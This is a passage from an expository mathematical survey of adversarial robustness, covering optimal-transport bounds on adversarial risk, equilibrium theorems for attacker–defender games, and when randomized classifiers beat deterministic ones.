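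Researchers have continued to overestimate the robustness of other kinds of ensemble. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a defence combining the layers of one network at several noisy resolutions was much weaker than its designers had reported.

### Mixtures against weaker or self-interested attackers

In the experiments in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker instead prepares perturbations on a substitute model, hoping they also fool the defender's model. Both sides choose between a defended and an undefended model. For some attacks, the defender's equilibrium strategy mixes the two. Against the OPS attack, the defender uses the undefended model about 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.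 The paper suggests that mixing defences with more distinct weaknesses might help more. An attacker with full knowledge of both models could do more damage, so these results are only weak evidence about adversarial risk as defined here.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025, revised 2026) study people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Each person wants the positive label, whatever the true label is, and incurs a cost that grows with the size of the change. They know the probabilities in the mixture but not which classifier will decide their case. Geary and Gouk prove that an equal mixture of two classifiers beats the best single one exactly when its improvement over their average risk exceeds their average excess risk. This condition has the same form as the one for adversarial risk.

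The improvement has a partly different source. Some people have to choose which classifier to satisfy, as in matching pennies. Others give up, because a change that would be worth its cost if approval were guaranteed is not worth it for a 50% chance. A lower chance of success would never deter an attacker with a fixed budget and no costs.

Geary and Gouk tested equal mixtures of two decision trees on three sets of financial and housing data. On the credit card fraud data, the two trees were on average about 0.04 less accurate than the best single tree, but mixing them added about 0.17, for a net gain of 0.13. The largest gains on the other two sets were 0.08 and 0.15. These figures come from a single split of the data, with the difficulty of changing one's data set at the level that favoured the mixture most. The advantage disappeared when changing one's data was very hard or very easy, and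 adding more trees brought little further benefit.

Keeping the choice of a single tree secret worked as well as the mixture, or better, while people acted alone. Once they pooled their experiences, they could work out which tree was in use, and on the fraud data the advantage of secrecy disappeared within 100 observations. The mixture kept its advantage even though everyone knew its composition, because each decision used a new random draw. The deterministic baseline was always a single tree from the same pool, so the experiments do not show whether a larger tree or a vote among trees could do as well.

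## The attacker's optimal strategy and equilibrium with two classes

An attacker who must commit before the defender chooses a classifier wants to make the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible without moving any point more than ε. With two classes and no restriction on the classifier, the attacker loses nothing by committing first, and an optimal attack comes from pairing class 1 data with class 2 data.

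### The ∞-Wasserstein ball

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the probability distributions of the inputs in class 1 and class 2. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution of two points, where the first point follows one distribution and the second follows the other. An attack plan for class 1 is a coupling of μ₁ with the distribution ν₁ of the displaced inputs. It respects the budget if the two points are at most ε apart with probability 1.

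The ∞-Wasserstein distance between μ₁ and ν₁ is the infimum of the r for which some coupling moves almost every point by at most r. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around μ₁ contains every distribution at distance ε or less. Any attack plan within the budget produces a distribution in this ball. Conversely, every distribution in the ball comes from such a plan because some coupling always attains the infimum, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* notes.

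The ∞-Wasserstein distance depends on the longest move, not the average one. If all class 1 data lie at 0 and class 2 is uniform on [0, 1], the distance between the classes is 1, although the average move is ½. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) uses these distributions to compare the usual attacker with one who only has to keep the average move within ε.

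Let the classes be equally likely and ε = ¼. The second attacker can spread class 1 over [0, ½] and compress class 2 into the same interval, which raises the lowest possible error to ½. The usual attacker can hide only the class 2 data in [0, ½], so the lowest adversarial risk is ¼. (Pydi and Jog use ε = ¾ and give the usual attacker a value of ⅜. With that budget, however, even the usual attacker can move all the data to ½, so both values are ½.)

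### The lowest risk as a matching cost

Suppose again that the classes are equally likely. Pair the class 1 data with the class 2 data by some coupling of μ₁ and μ₂, and charge 1 for each pair more than 2ε apart and 0 for every other pair. Let D_ε be the lowest possible average charge. The lowest adversarial risk is then

R* = ½(1 − D_ε).

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this formula first. The lower bound follows from the constraint in the earlier two-point example. Let q₁(x₁) and q₂(x₂) again be the probabilities of a correct answer under the worst attacks on x₁ and x₂. They add up to at most 1 if the points are at most 2ε apart and so share an attack point, and to at most 2 otherwise. In both cases,

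q₁(x₁) + q₂(x₂) ≤ 1 + (the charge for the pair).

The average of the left side over all pairs is twice the classifier's accuracy under attack, or 2(1 − R). So R ≥ ½(1 − average charge) for every coupling, and the coupling with the smallest average charge gives the best bound.

It remains to find classifiers whose risks approach the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues used Kantorovich duality, a general theorem about transport costs. Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof based on a special case of it, Strassen's theorem, which in Euclidean space gives

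D_ε = sup { μ₁(A) − μ₂(A^2ε) : A closed }.

Let A be a set that comes close to this supremum, and let the classifier answer 1 on A^ε and 2 elsewhere. The attacker cannot cause an error on class 1 data in A, because their ε-balls lie in A^ε. The attacker can cause an error on class 2 data only within ε of A^ε, and all such points lie in A^2ε. The adversarial risk is therefore at most ½(1 − μ₁(A) + μ₂(A^2ε)), which is close to ½(1 − D_ε).

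The first half of the proof requires that any two points at most 2ε apart have a point within ε of both. In 2022, Pydi and Jog stated the formula for every Polish space, but this condition fails in some of them. Suppose the space has only two points, 1.5 apart, with one class at each, and ε = 1. The attacker cannot move anything, so the lowest risk is 0, but the formula gives ½. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a pair in the formula exactly when its two ε-balls are disjoint.

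The same 2022 paper extends the formula to unequal class probabilities by leaving part of the more common class unpaired. In general, R* equals the largest amount of probability that one can pair off between the classes when the points in each pair are at most 2ε apart. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* identifies this as an optimal partial transport problem. With more than two classes, the pairs become larger groups.

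In the earlier example with masses 0.6 and 0.4 at distance 1.5, one can pair off 0.4, so the lowest risk is 0.4. The rule also confirms that R* = 0.1 for Frank's distribution with striped minimizers, where ε = ⅛. Class 2 has total probability 0.1. Shifting its data in [0, ¼] right by ¼ and the rest left by ¼ pairs all of it with class 1 data, which are three times as dense where the shifted data land.

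Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for finite data, the formula is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. Suppose each class has n equally likely points, and two points of different classes are connected if they are at most 2ε apart. By the theorem, the largest number of connections that share no endpoints equals the smallest number of points needed to touch every connection. If this number is M, a deterministic classifier can sacrifice those M points and protect all the others, so R* = M/(2n).

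### From a matching to an attack

The optimal coupling also gives the attacker a strategy. For each coupled pair at most 2ε apart, the attacker moves both points to their midpoint, so neither moves more than ε. The attacker leaves all other points where they are.

The total variation distance TV(ν₁, ν₂) between two distributions is the largest value of ν₁(A) − ν₂(A) over all sets A. If ν₁ and ν₂ are the displaced distributions of two equally likely classes, the best classifier has error ½(1 − TV(ν₁, ν₂)). After the midpoint attack, a share 1 − D_ε of each class coincides with the other class, so the total variation distance is at most D_ε. Every classifier then has error at least ½(1 − D_ε) = R*, so max-min equals min-max.

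No attack can bring the total variation distance between the two classes below D_ε. If an attack makes a share s of the classes coincide, each class 1 point in that share can be paired with a class 2 point that lands in the same place. These points started at most 2ε apart, so the pairing yields a coupling with an average charge of at most 1 − s, and therefore D_ε ≤ 1 − s. Bhagoji and colleagues had already joined attack plans in this way, and Pydi and Jog used the idea in 2022 to prove that D_ε is the smallest total variation distance between the two ∞-Wasserstein balls.

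A coupling may pair one data point with several others, in which case the midpoint attack splits that point's probability among the midpoints. Suppose that class 1 has probability ½ at 0, class 2 has probability ¼ at each of −1.5 and 1.5, and ε = 1. Both class 2 points are within 2ε of the class 1 point, so R* = ½. To reach this value when committing first, the attacker sends half of the class 1 data to −0.75 and half to 0.75, and moves the class 2 data from −1.5 to −0.75 and from 1.5 to 0.75.

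An attack map must send all the class 1 data to one place. The attacker cannot bring both class 2 points there, since they are 3 apart, so the defender can always keep the error to ¼. With attack maps, max-min is ¼ while min-max is still ½, so there is no equilibrium.

### Pydi and Jog's equilibrium theorem

In the game that Pydi and Jog studied in 2022, the defender chooses a decision region A and the attacker chooses two distributions, one from the ball around μ₁ and one from the ball around μ₂. They call an equilibrium of this game pure even though the attacker may split the probability at a data point, as in the last example. The theorem therefore does not conflict with proofs that there is no pure equilibrium in other games, where the attacker can only use maps or is penalized for moving points.

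Their theorem for Euclidean space covers any class probabilities and any budget. Min-max equals max-min, some decision region attains the min-max, and some pair of distributions attains the max-min. The proof uses Huber and Strassen's 1973 theory of statistical tests between two sets of distributions. The theory requires the largest probability that the attacker can move into a region E to be submodular. For class 1, this probability is μ₁(E^ε), which is submodular because (E ∪ F)^ε equals E^ε ∪ F^ε and (E ∩ F)^ε lies inside E^ε ∩ F^ε.

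Pydi and Jog allow any Lebesgue measurable region, whose risk may be undefined if the classes lack densities. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, take the theorem to be about distributions with densities. They prove a version that needs no densities and gives a Borel classifier. They also state a minimax theorem for surrogate losses.

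Outside Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog require the midpoint property, which means that for any two points there is a third at half their distance from each. Every normed vector space has this property, but a space in which all distinct points are at distance 1 does not. In Polish spaces with the property, min-max equals max-min for any class probabilities. If the classes are equally likely, the midpoint attack is also optimal, but the theorem does not guarantee an optimal classifier. For unequal class probabilities, it guarantees neither an optimal classifier nor an optimal attack.

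An equilibrium with a deterministic classifier also rules out a randomization gap. Against the equilibrium attack, no randomized classifier has a lower error than the best deterministic one, whose error is R*. The threshold theorem gives the same conclusion, but here a single attack establishes the bound for all classifiers.

To check a proposed equilibrium, one can use conditions that Frank derived from the minimax theorem. A classifier and an attack within the budget are both optimal if and only if

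- no other attack within the budget causes the classifier more errors in either class, and
- the classifier gives almost every displaced point the label that is more likely there after the attack.

### Two Gaussian classes

In the earlier Gaussian example, the classes are equally likely, class 1 has mean 1, class 2 has mean −1, and both variances are 1. At ε = 0.5, the threshold at 0 has ordinary risk Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159 and adversarial risk Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

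Suppose the attacker commits to shifting all class 1 data left by 0.5 and all class 2 data right by 0.5. The shifted classes are normal with means 0.5 and −0.5, and the best classifier for them is again the threshold at 0, with error Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309. Therefore, no classifier can have a lower adversarial risk, and no attacker who commits first can force a higher error, so both strategies are optimal.

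An attack that is a best reply to the threshold can be a poor choice for an attacker who commits first. Suppose the attacker moves only the points that can cross the boundary. The class 1 data in [0, 0.5) move left by 0.5, and the class 2 data in [−0.5, 0) move to 0. The threshold classifier, which assigns 0 to class 1, still errs 30.9% of the time. But [−0.5, 0) now contains only class 1 data, and [0, 0.5) contains only class 2 data. A defender who swaps the labels on these intervals errs only on the class 1 data below −0.5 and the class 2 data from 0.5 upward. The error is then Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.067, which is lower than without an attack.

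Pydi and Jog derived the same optimum in 2019 from a coupling that pairs each class 2 point x with the class 1 point x + 1, as far as the densities allow. These pairs cover about 61.7% of each class, so D_ε ≈ 0.383 and R* ≈ 0.309. Pairing the points in order from left to right minimizes the average squared distance, but it would be useless here because every pair would be 2 apart and incur the full charge.

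The midpoint attack based on the lower-cost coupling is a second optimal attack. It splits the class 2 probability at −1.5, for example, moving about 37% of it to −1 and leaving the rest in place. The shift is an attack map, so this game has an equilibrium even if the attacker is not allowed to split probability.

### Other Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues extend the shift argument to any number of dimensions for classes that are equally likely and have the same covariance matrix. The allowed perturbations must form a closed convex set symmetric about 0, such as a ball in any norm. An optimal attack shifts each class by a constant, chosen to bring the means as close together as possible relative to the spread of the data. A linear classifier is optimal against this attack.

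The best linear classifier may change with the attacker's budget. Suppose the means are (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), the features are independent with variance 1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. The attacker removes all the difference in the second feature and half the difference in the first. The optimal robust classifier therefore ignores the second feature and has adversarial risk 0.309. The ordinary Bayes classifier uses both features, and has a lower ordinary risk (0.148 instead of 0.159) but a higher adversarial risk (0.337).

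If the variances differ, the boundary can move by more than ε. Pydi and Jog consider two normally distributed classes on the line, both with mean 0, where the optimal classifier predicts the wider class outside an interval from −m to m. With standard deviations 2 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 raises m from about 1.36 to 2.35 and the lowest risk from 0.34 to 0.46. They prove that this classifier is optimal by dividing the line into five regions for each class, pairing the corresponding regions, and checking that the cost of the coupling matches the risk.

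### Uniqueness and sampling

The Gaussian example has two optimal attacks, so the optimal attack need not be unique under a fixed budget. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* proves that it is unique when the attacker instead faces a smoother penalty, such as the square of the distance, and the classes have densities with connected supports. In that model, the defender may use a randomized classifier.

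With these smoother costs, pairs of optimal classifiers and attacks computed from ever larger samples have subsequences that converge to an equilibrium for the true distribution. With a fixed budget, this stability can fail because a tiny change in the distribution can make the lowest risk jump. In the earlier example with equal masses at 0 and 2, the lowest risk at ε = 1 is ½, but moving the second mass to 2 + 1/n reduces it to 0, however large n is.

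### The lowest risk on image data

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest risk for pairs of classes from three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, listed the pairs of images at most 2ε apart in Euclidean distance, and found an optimal matching with a standard algorithm.

They then compared the minimum with the error of adversarially trained networks under a gradient attack. The networks' error was above the minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training did not converge beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack could only widen the gap, since it would raise the networks' measured error but not the minimum.

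On average over samples, the minimum computed for the sampled images is no higher than the minimum for the whole distribution, because the defender can fit the classifier to the sample. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, the sampled classes were so well separated that the bound was of little interest. Therefore, for these pairs of classes, overlap between the training images under such attacks cannot explain much of a network's adversarial error.

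## Why some games have no pure equilibrium

The equilibrium theorem for two classes assumes that the attacker can split the probability at a data point and incurs no penalty for moving it. If either assumption fails, an equilibrium may not exist. Pinot and colleagues drop both, since their attacker uses maps, which cannot split the probability at a point, and incurs a penalty. The penalty alone is enough for their proof.

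### An attacker who pays to move points

In their game there are two classes, and the inputs lie in Euclidean space or a subset of it. The defender picks a continuous function g and answers 1 where g is positive and 2 where it is negative. A point where g = 0 counts as an error for both classes. The attacker picks one attack map for each class, and neither map may move a point farther than ε, which is below 1. The defender tries to minimize, and the attacker to maximize,

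r(h, a) − λΩ(a),

where r(h, a) is the expected error and λ is a number strictly between 0 and 1. The penalty Ω(a) takes one of two forms. The mass penalty is the probability that the attacker moves a data point, and the norm penalty is the average distance moved. Pinot and colleagues justify the penalties by an attacker's limited resources and wish to avoid detection. The budget still applies. (Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as a replacement for the budget, but this game has both.)

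The theorem also assumes that the data have full support, so both classes have positive probability in every neighbourhood of every input. Given these assumptions, no pure equilibrium exists under either penalty, for any λ between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with any classifier h and a best attack on it. In the class 1 data, if h already gets a point wrong, the attacker gains 1 by leaving it alone and less by moving it. If h gets the point right and no error is within reach, moving it only incurs a penalty. The attacker therefore moves a point only if h gets it right and an error is within reach. Such a move gains 1 − λ under the mass penalty and 1 − λd under the norm penalty, where d is the distance to the nearest error. Both gains are positive because λ and d are below 1.

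The attacker can reach an error from the strip just inside the region labelled 1, so the attack moves all class 1 data out of this strip and brings none in. The strip still contains class 2 data, because full support means some were there originally and the attacker has no reason to move points that h already misclassifies. The defender can therefore do better by answering 2 in part of the strip. So h is not a best reply to its own best attack, and no pair of strategies is stable. The same argument works if the attacker may use plans, since an optimal plan also removes all class 1 data from the strip.

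### Two exceptions

The proof requires such a strip, and a constant classifier has none. Suppose both classes have the same distribution of inputs and class 1 makes up 60% of the data. Against a classifier that always answers 1, the attacker's best choice is to move nothing, and if nothing moves, the defender's best choice is to always answer 1. This is a pure equilibrium with value 0.4, even though the example satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

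If the inputs fill all of Euclidean space, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when a constant classifier is optimal on clean data. For the earlier pair of normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 1, this happens when the wider class makes up at least two thirds of the data. It never happens for two normal classes with the same variance and different means.

The theorem also depends on full support. Meunier and colleagues point out that if the two classes are more than 2ε apart, the classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class has adversarial risk 0. An attacker who is penalized for every move then leaves the inputs unchanged, and there is again a pure equilibrium. A finite training set never has full support, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the image samples on which researchers compute optimal risks.

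### The penalty in the two-Gaussian game

In the earlier game with means −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold at 0 is in equilibrium with the attack that shifts each class by 0.5 toward the other. Pinot and colleagues illustrate an equilibrium of this kind and call it trivial, because the attacker moves points even when doing so achieves nothing.

Most of the moves are useless against the threshold. It misclassifies 15.9% of the data without any attack, and another 69.1% is too far away to cross it. The attack causes errors on only the remaining 15.0%.

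But the useless moves keep the defender from changing the classifier, because they bring new data into the strips next to the boundary to replace the data that the attacker has pushed across. Under the mass penalty with λ = 0.1, the full shift gives the attacker 0.309 − 0.1 = 0.209, while moving only the 15.0% gives 0.309 − 0.015 = 0.294, so the attacker drops the useless moves. As calculated earlier, the defender can then reduce the error to 0.067 by swapping the labels in the two strips, and the attacker has to change the attack again.

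The exact equilibrium disappears however small λ is, but an approximate one remains. The threshold is still a best reply to the shift, because the penalty does not depend on the classifier, and the attacker can gain only 0.85λ by leaving out the useless moves. More generally, the mass penalty never exceeds λ, so adding it to a game in attack maps lets neither player gain more than λ by deviating from an equilibrium of the game without the penalty. With λ = 0.001, neither player in the Gaussian game can gain more than a tenth of a percentage point by deviating from the old equilibrium.

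### Mixtures against a penalized attacker

Pinot and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for any deterministic classifier h₁, some mixture of h₁ and another classifier h₂ beats h₁. Here h₂ is a best reply to the best attack on h₁. Under the mass penalty, the mixture may use h₁ with any probability α satisfying max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1.

In the proof, h₂ differs from h₁ only in the strip S, where h₁ predicts class 1 and h₂ predicts class 2. The table shows how much the attacker can gain from each kind of data point after subtracting the penalty. For all other data points, the attacker's gain is the same under both classifiers.

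| Data points | Against h₁ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, in S | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Class 2, in S | 1 | α |
| Class 1, beyond S but within ε of it | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2, labelled 2 but within ε of S | 1 − λ | α − λ |

The conditions on α ensure that the mixture does no worse on class 1. Because α is above λ, the attacker still prefers moving class 1 data out of S to leaving them there in case the defender draws h₂. Because α is above 1 − λ, the defender draws h₂ too rarely to make moving safe class 1 data into S worthwhile. The improvement is therefore 1 − α times the probability of the class 2 data in the second and fourth rows.

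These data make up 12.1% of the total in the Gaussian example. With λ = 0.1, α must be above 0.9, so the guaranteed improvement is less than 0.1 × 0.121, or about 0.012. The penalized risk falls from 0.294 to about 0.281 at best. In general, 1 − α is less than λ, so the guaranteed improvement goes to zero as the penalty does. Under the norm penalty, the corresponding theorem requires 1 − α to be less than λε, which is smaller still.

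A constant classifier is again an exception. In the example where the classes have the same distribution, no mixture has a penalized risk below 0.4, because the attacker can always leave the data unchanged.

With two classes and no penalty, every randomized classifier has a threshold rule that is at least as good. The proof of this fails when there is a penalty. Suppose that λ = 0.1 and that the mixture is always right at a class 2 data point but wrong with probability ½ at the best attack point. Attacking the mixture gains ½ − 0.1 = 0.4. Half of the threshold rules fail at the attack point, and attacking one of those gains 0.9. The attacker gains nothing against the other half and leaves the data point alone, so the average over all threshold rules is 0.45, which is more than the 0.4 for the mixture. The average is higher because an attacker who faces a threshold rule incurs the penalty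 only for moves that succeed, while one who faces a mixture incurs it before knowing which classifier the defender will draw. The loan applicants studied by Geary and Gouk gave up for a similar reason when approval became uncertain.

The theorem gives little support to the ensemble that Pinot and colleagues tested, which used its first network with probability 0.8. That probability satisfies the theorem's condition only if λ is between 0.2 and 0.8, but the reported accuracies include no penalty for moving images.

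Pinot and colleagues also draw two broader conclusions from the missing equilibrium. The first is that no deterministic classifier can ensure optimal robustness against every attack. This is true in the sense that no classifier is a best reply to every attack, but a deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case risk. The second is that max-min is always strictly below min-max, so an attack designed without knowing the classifier is never as good as one designed for a known classifier. A missing equilibrium doesn't prove this, because the two values can be equal when one player has no optimal strategy. The strict inequality does follow from the second theorem if some deterministic classifier attains the min-max and a mixture has a lower worst-case value, because max-min cannot exceed that value.

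### Equilibrium when both players randomize

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players may randomize. Meunier and colleagues answered much of this question for the game without a penalty, where the defender chooses a probability distribution over a family of classifiers and the attacker chooses any attack plan within the budget. Their result allows any number of classes but requires a complete, separable input space with compact closed balls, such as Euclidean space. The loss must be measurable, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. With two classes, the zero-one loss of a neural network with continuous outputs meets these conditions if ties count as errors.

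Under these conditions min-max equals max-min, and the attacker always has an optimal plan. The defender may have no optimal mixture, but for every δ > 0 there is a mixture whose adversarial risk is within δ of the minimum. This mixture and the attacker's optimal plan form an approximate equilibrium.

The proof applies a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which needs three properties:

- The expected loss is linear in the defender's probabilities and in the attacker's.
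- The distributions that the attacker can produce form a convex, compact set. Averaging two attack plans gives another plan. The budget keeps probability from escaping to infinity, and a limit of plans within the budget is also within it.
- For a fixed mixture, the expected loss is upper semicontinuous in the attacker's distribution, so it cannot suddenly drop when a sequence of attacks reaches its limit.

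The set of attack maps is generally not convex. If two maps send the same data point to different places, their average splits the point's probability between those places, so it is a plan but not a map.

The proof also covers both of Pinot and colleagues' penalties if the attacker chooses a plan and is penalized for the moves in it. The penalties are linear in the plan and cannot jump upward in the limit, so the penalized game also has approximate equilibria when both players may randomize.

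An exact equilibrium requires the defender to have an optimal mixture. A finite family always has one, because the adversarial risk is a continuous function of finitely many probabilities. For an infinite family, Meunier and colleagues assume that the set of parameters is compact and that the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning it cannot suddenly rise in the limit. The zero-one loss usually violates the second condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a changing parameter produces a tie.

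For example, let ε = 1. Half of the data are at 0 and belong to class 1. The rest belong to class 2 and lie at 2 + 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, with probability 1/2^(n+1) each. For every θ from 0 to 1, the family has a classifier with g(x) = 1 + θ − x, which switches from 1 to 2 at 1 + θ. If θ is positive, the attacker can defeat only the class 2 points with 1/n ≤ θ, so the risk tends to 0 as θ tends to 0. At θ = 0, however, the attacker can move the class 1 data to the tie at 1, and the risk is ½. Every mixture also has positive risk, because it gives positive probability to θ = 0 or to positive values of θ, and the attacker can exploit either. The game therefore has no exact equilibrium, even though the set of parameters is compact. If the classifier with θ = 0 could answer 1 at the tie, its risk would be 0.

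Once the attacker has committed, mixing does not lower the defender's minimum error, so max-min is the same whether or not the defender may mix. For families that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the difference between min-max and max-min with deterministic classifiers therefore equals the family's randomization gap, which is ¼ in the earlier game with f₁ and f₂. If the gap is zero and a deterministic classifier attains the minimum, that classifier and the attacker's optimal plan form an equilibrium.

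For a finite family, Meunier and colleagues also give a method for computing a nearly optimal mixture. Each round finds the best attack on the current mixture, then moves probability away from the classifiers that the attack fools most often. With L classifiers and exact attacks, T rounds bring the adversarial risk on the training data within 2√(L/T) of the minimum. For ten classifiers, 4,000 rounds are enough to come within 0.1. However, they show that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, even for mixtures of linear classifiers.

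### An attacker who cannot split a data point

Without a penalty, restricting the attacker to maps can remove the equilibrium. In the earlier example with ε = 1, class 1 has probability ½ at 0 and class 2 has probability ¼ at each of −1.5 and 1.5. The min-max risk is ½, but an attacker who commits first to a map can force a risk of only ¼.

Both constant classifiers are optimal, but neither is part of an equilibrium, because whatever map the attacker chooses, the defender can switch to a classifier with an error of at most ¼.

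With two classes and an unrestricted choice of classifier, letting the defender randomize changes neither value, so there is still no equilibrium. The lack of an equilibrium in attack maps is therefore not in itself a reason to randomize the classifier.

The game has an equilibrium again if the attacker may split the class 1 data equally between −0.75 and 0.75, as in the earlier attack plan. Tossing a coin to decide where to send all the class 1 data would have the same effect, as long as the defender does not see the result. Meunier and colleagues therefore call an attacker who uses plans "randomized".

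The problem in this example arises because probability is concentrated at a single point. If the class 1 data were spread evenly over [−0.01, 0.01], a map could send the left half to −0.75 and the right half to 0.75. This map would force an error of ½ without splitting any point, and either constant classifier would form an equilibrium with it.

### The theorems side by side

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain the conflict between the theorems partly by the size of the classifier family, since results about all measurable classifiers need not hold for linear rules or networks of a fixed depth. The family's size explains why mixing f₁ and f₂ helps, but not why Pinot and colleagues find no equilibrium. Their family is very large and contains the optimal classifier in the Gaussian game, where the penalty prevents an equilibrium.

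In the table, "any reply" means that the attacker responds to a fixed classifier. Maps and plans then give the same adversarial risk.

| Theorem | Classes | Classifiers | Attacker's strategies | Penalty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues, first theorem | 2 | Signs of continuous functions | Maps | Yes | No pure equilibrium, except in cases such as an optimal constant classifier |
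| Pinot and colleagues, second theorem | 2 | Mixtures of two such classifiers | Maps | Yes | Some mixture beats each deterministic classifier that has a strip open to attack |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | Mixtures over a given family | Plans | No | Min-max equals max-min; an exact equilibrium exists for finite families |
| Pydi and Jog | 2 | All measurable decision regions in Euclidean space | Plans | No | An equilibrium with a deterministic classifier exists |
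| Awasthi and colleagues | 2 | All universally measurable decision regions in Euclidean space | Any reply | No | An optimal deterministic classifier exists if at least one class has a density |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues | 2 | Any randomized classifier and its threshold rules | Any reply | No | Some threshold rule does at least as well as the randomized classifier |

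## A three-class example where randomization lowers the risk

With two classes, for every randomized classifier there is a threshold rule that is at least as robust. A counterexample with three data points from three classes shows that this does not hold in general. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, and Dai and colleagues found it independently.

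Let ε = 1, and put three data points, one from each class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.9. Each has probability ⅓. The midpoint of a side is 0.95 from the corners at its two ends, so the attacker can move either of those data points there. But the center of the triangle is about 1.097 from each corner, which is too far for the attacker, and every other point in the plane is farther than that from at least one corner. The three ε-balls around the data points therefore overlap in pairs but have no point in common.

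An equilateral triangle with side s has this property whenever √3·ε < s ≤ 2ε. The upper limit makes the balls overlap in pairs, and the lower limit keeps the center, which is s/√3 from each corner, outside all three balls. Other triangles work too, but only if all their angles are acute. In a right or obtuse triangle, the midpoint of the longest side is at least as close to the third corner as to the other two, so if the balls overlap in pairs, the midpoint lies in all three.

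The example needs at least two dimensions, because three intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always share a point. It also cannot arise when the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. The balls are then cubes, and applying the interval argument to each coordinate gives a point common to all three. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) prove this for groups of any size, although randomization can still lower the risk for larger arrangements of data under such a budget.

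### The best classifiers of each kind

A deterministic classifier cannot protect any two of the corners at once, because their balls share a point and their labels differ. So an adversary can cause errors on at least two of the three corners, and the adversarial risk is at least ⅔. The classifier that always answers 1 attains this value.

A randomized classifier can do better. Wherever two balls overlap, it chooses between the labels of their centers with equal probability. In the rest of each ball it always gives the center's label, and outside the balls its answer doesn't matter. No point lies in all three balls, so the classifier never has to split the probability three ways. The attacker does best by moving a data point into an overlap, where the classifier is still right half the time, so the adversarial risk is ½. The classifier makes no errors on clean data because each data point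 lies only in its own ball.

Tossing a coin between two deterministic classifiers, g₁ and g₂, gives the same result. Suppose g₁ outputs 1 in the overlap of balls 1 and 2, 2 in the overlap of balls 2 and 3, and 3 in the overlap of balls 3 and 1, and g₂ outputs the other label in each overlap. The attacker can make either classifier misclassify every data point, so each has adversarial risk 1. But for any given data point, the two classifiers err in different overlaps, so no single perturbation makes both err. The matching penny gap is therefore ½ at every data point, and the mixture has risk 1 − ½ = ½.

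The earlier coin toss between f₁ and f₂ also had lower risk than either classifier alone, but a constant classifier had even lower risk. Here the mixture has lower risk than every deterministic classifier, so no three-class version of the threshold rule can turn it into a deterministic classifier with equally low risk.

### The attack that proves ½ optimal

Suppose the attacker commits first and sends half of each data point's probability to the midpoint of each adjacent side. Each midpoint then holds probability ⅙ from each of two classes. Any classifier is right at most half the time at these midpoints, so no classifier has adversarial risk below ½. The attack and the randomized classifier form an equilibrium.

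The attacker has to split the data points to achieve this. An attack map can bring at most two of them together, so the defender can correctly classify the third and one of those two. An attacker who must commit to a map can therefore force an error of only ⅓.

No deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium here, because its worst-case error is at least ⅔, while an attacker who commits first can force an error of only ½. García Trillos and colleagues reach this conclusion by arguing that, once the attacker has responded to a deterministic classifier, the defender can switch to one that makes no errors. This isn't always possible, because the midpoint attack is a best reply to "always 1" and every classifier errs at least half the time against it. The defender still gains by switching, since the error falls from ⅔ to ½.

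### Unequal masses

Now let the three data points have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃. A deterministic classifier does best by protecting the most probable point, so its best accuracy under attack is p₁. A randomized classifier's best accuracy under attack is the larger of p₁ and ½.

If p₁ is below ½, the classifier that splits each overlap equally still has accuracy ½, whatever the masses. To prove that this is optimal, the attacker sends

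- ½ − p₃ from each of classes 1 and 2 to the midpoint between them,
- ½ − p₂ from each of classes 1 and 3 to theirs, and
- ½ − p₁ from each of classes 2 and 3 to theirs.

These amounts use up all the data, and the two classes at each midpoint have equal mass. With masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the amounts are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The lowest risk is 0.5 for randomized classifiers and 0.6 for deterministic ones.

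If p₁ is at least ½, classes 2 and 3 together cannot outweigh class 1. The attacker pairs all the data from classes 2 and 3 with an equal amount from class 1 and leaves the rest of class 1 in place. Every classifier then has accuracy at most p₁, which a classifier that always predicts class 1 attains, so randomization does not help. García Trillos and colleagues show that the attacker should not use the midpoint between classes 2 and 3 in this case. Pairing an amount η of class 2 with the same amount of class 3 there would raise the defender's best accuracy to p₁ + η.

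The randomization gap is therefore ½ − p₁ when p₁ is below ½, and zero otherwise. It reaches its maximum of ⅙ when the masses are equal.

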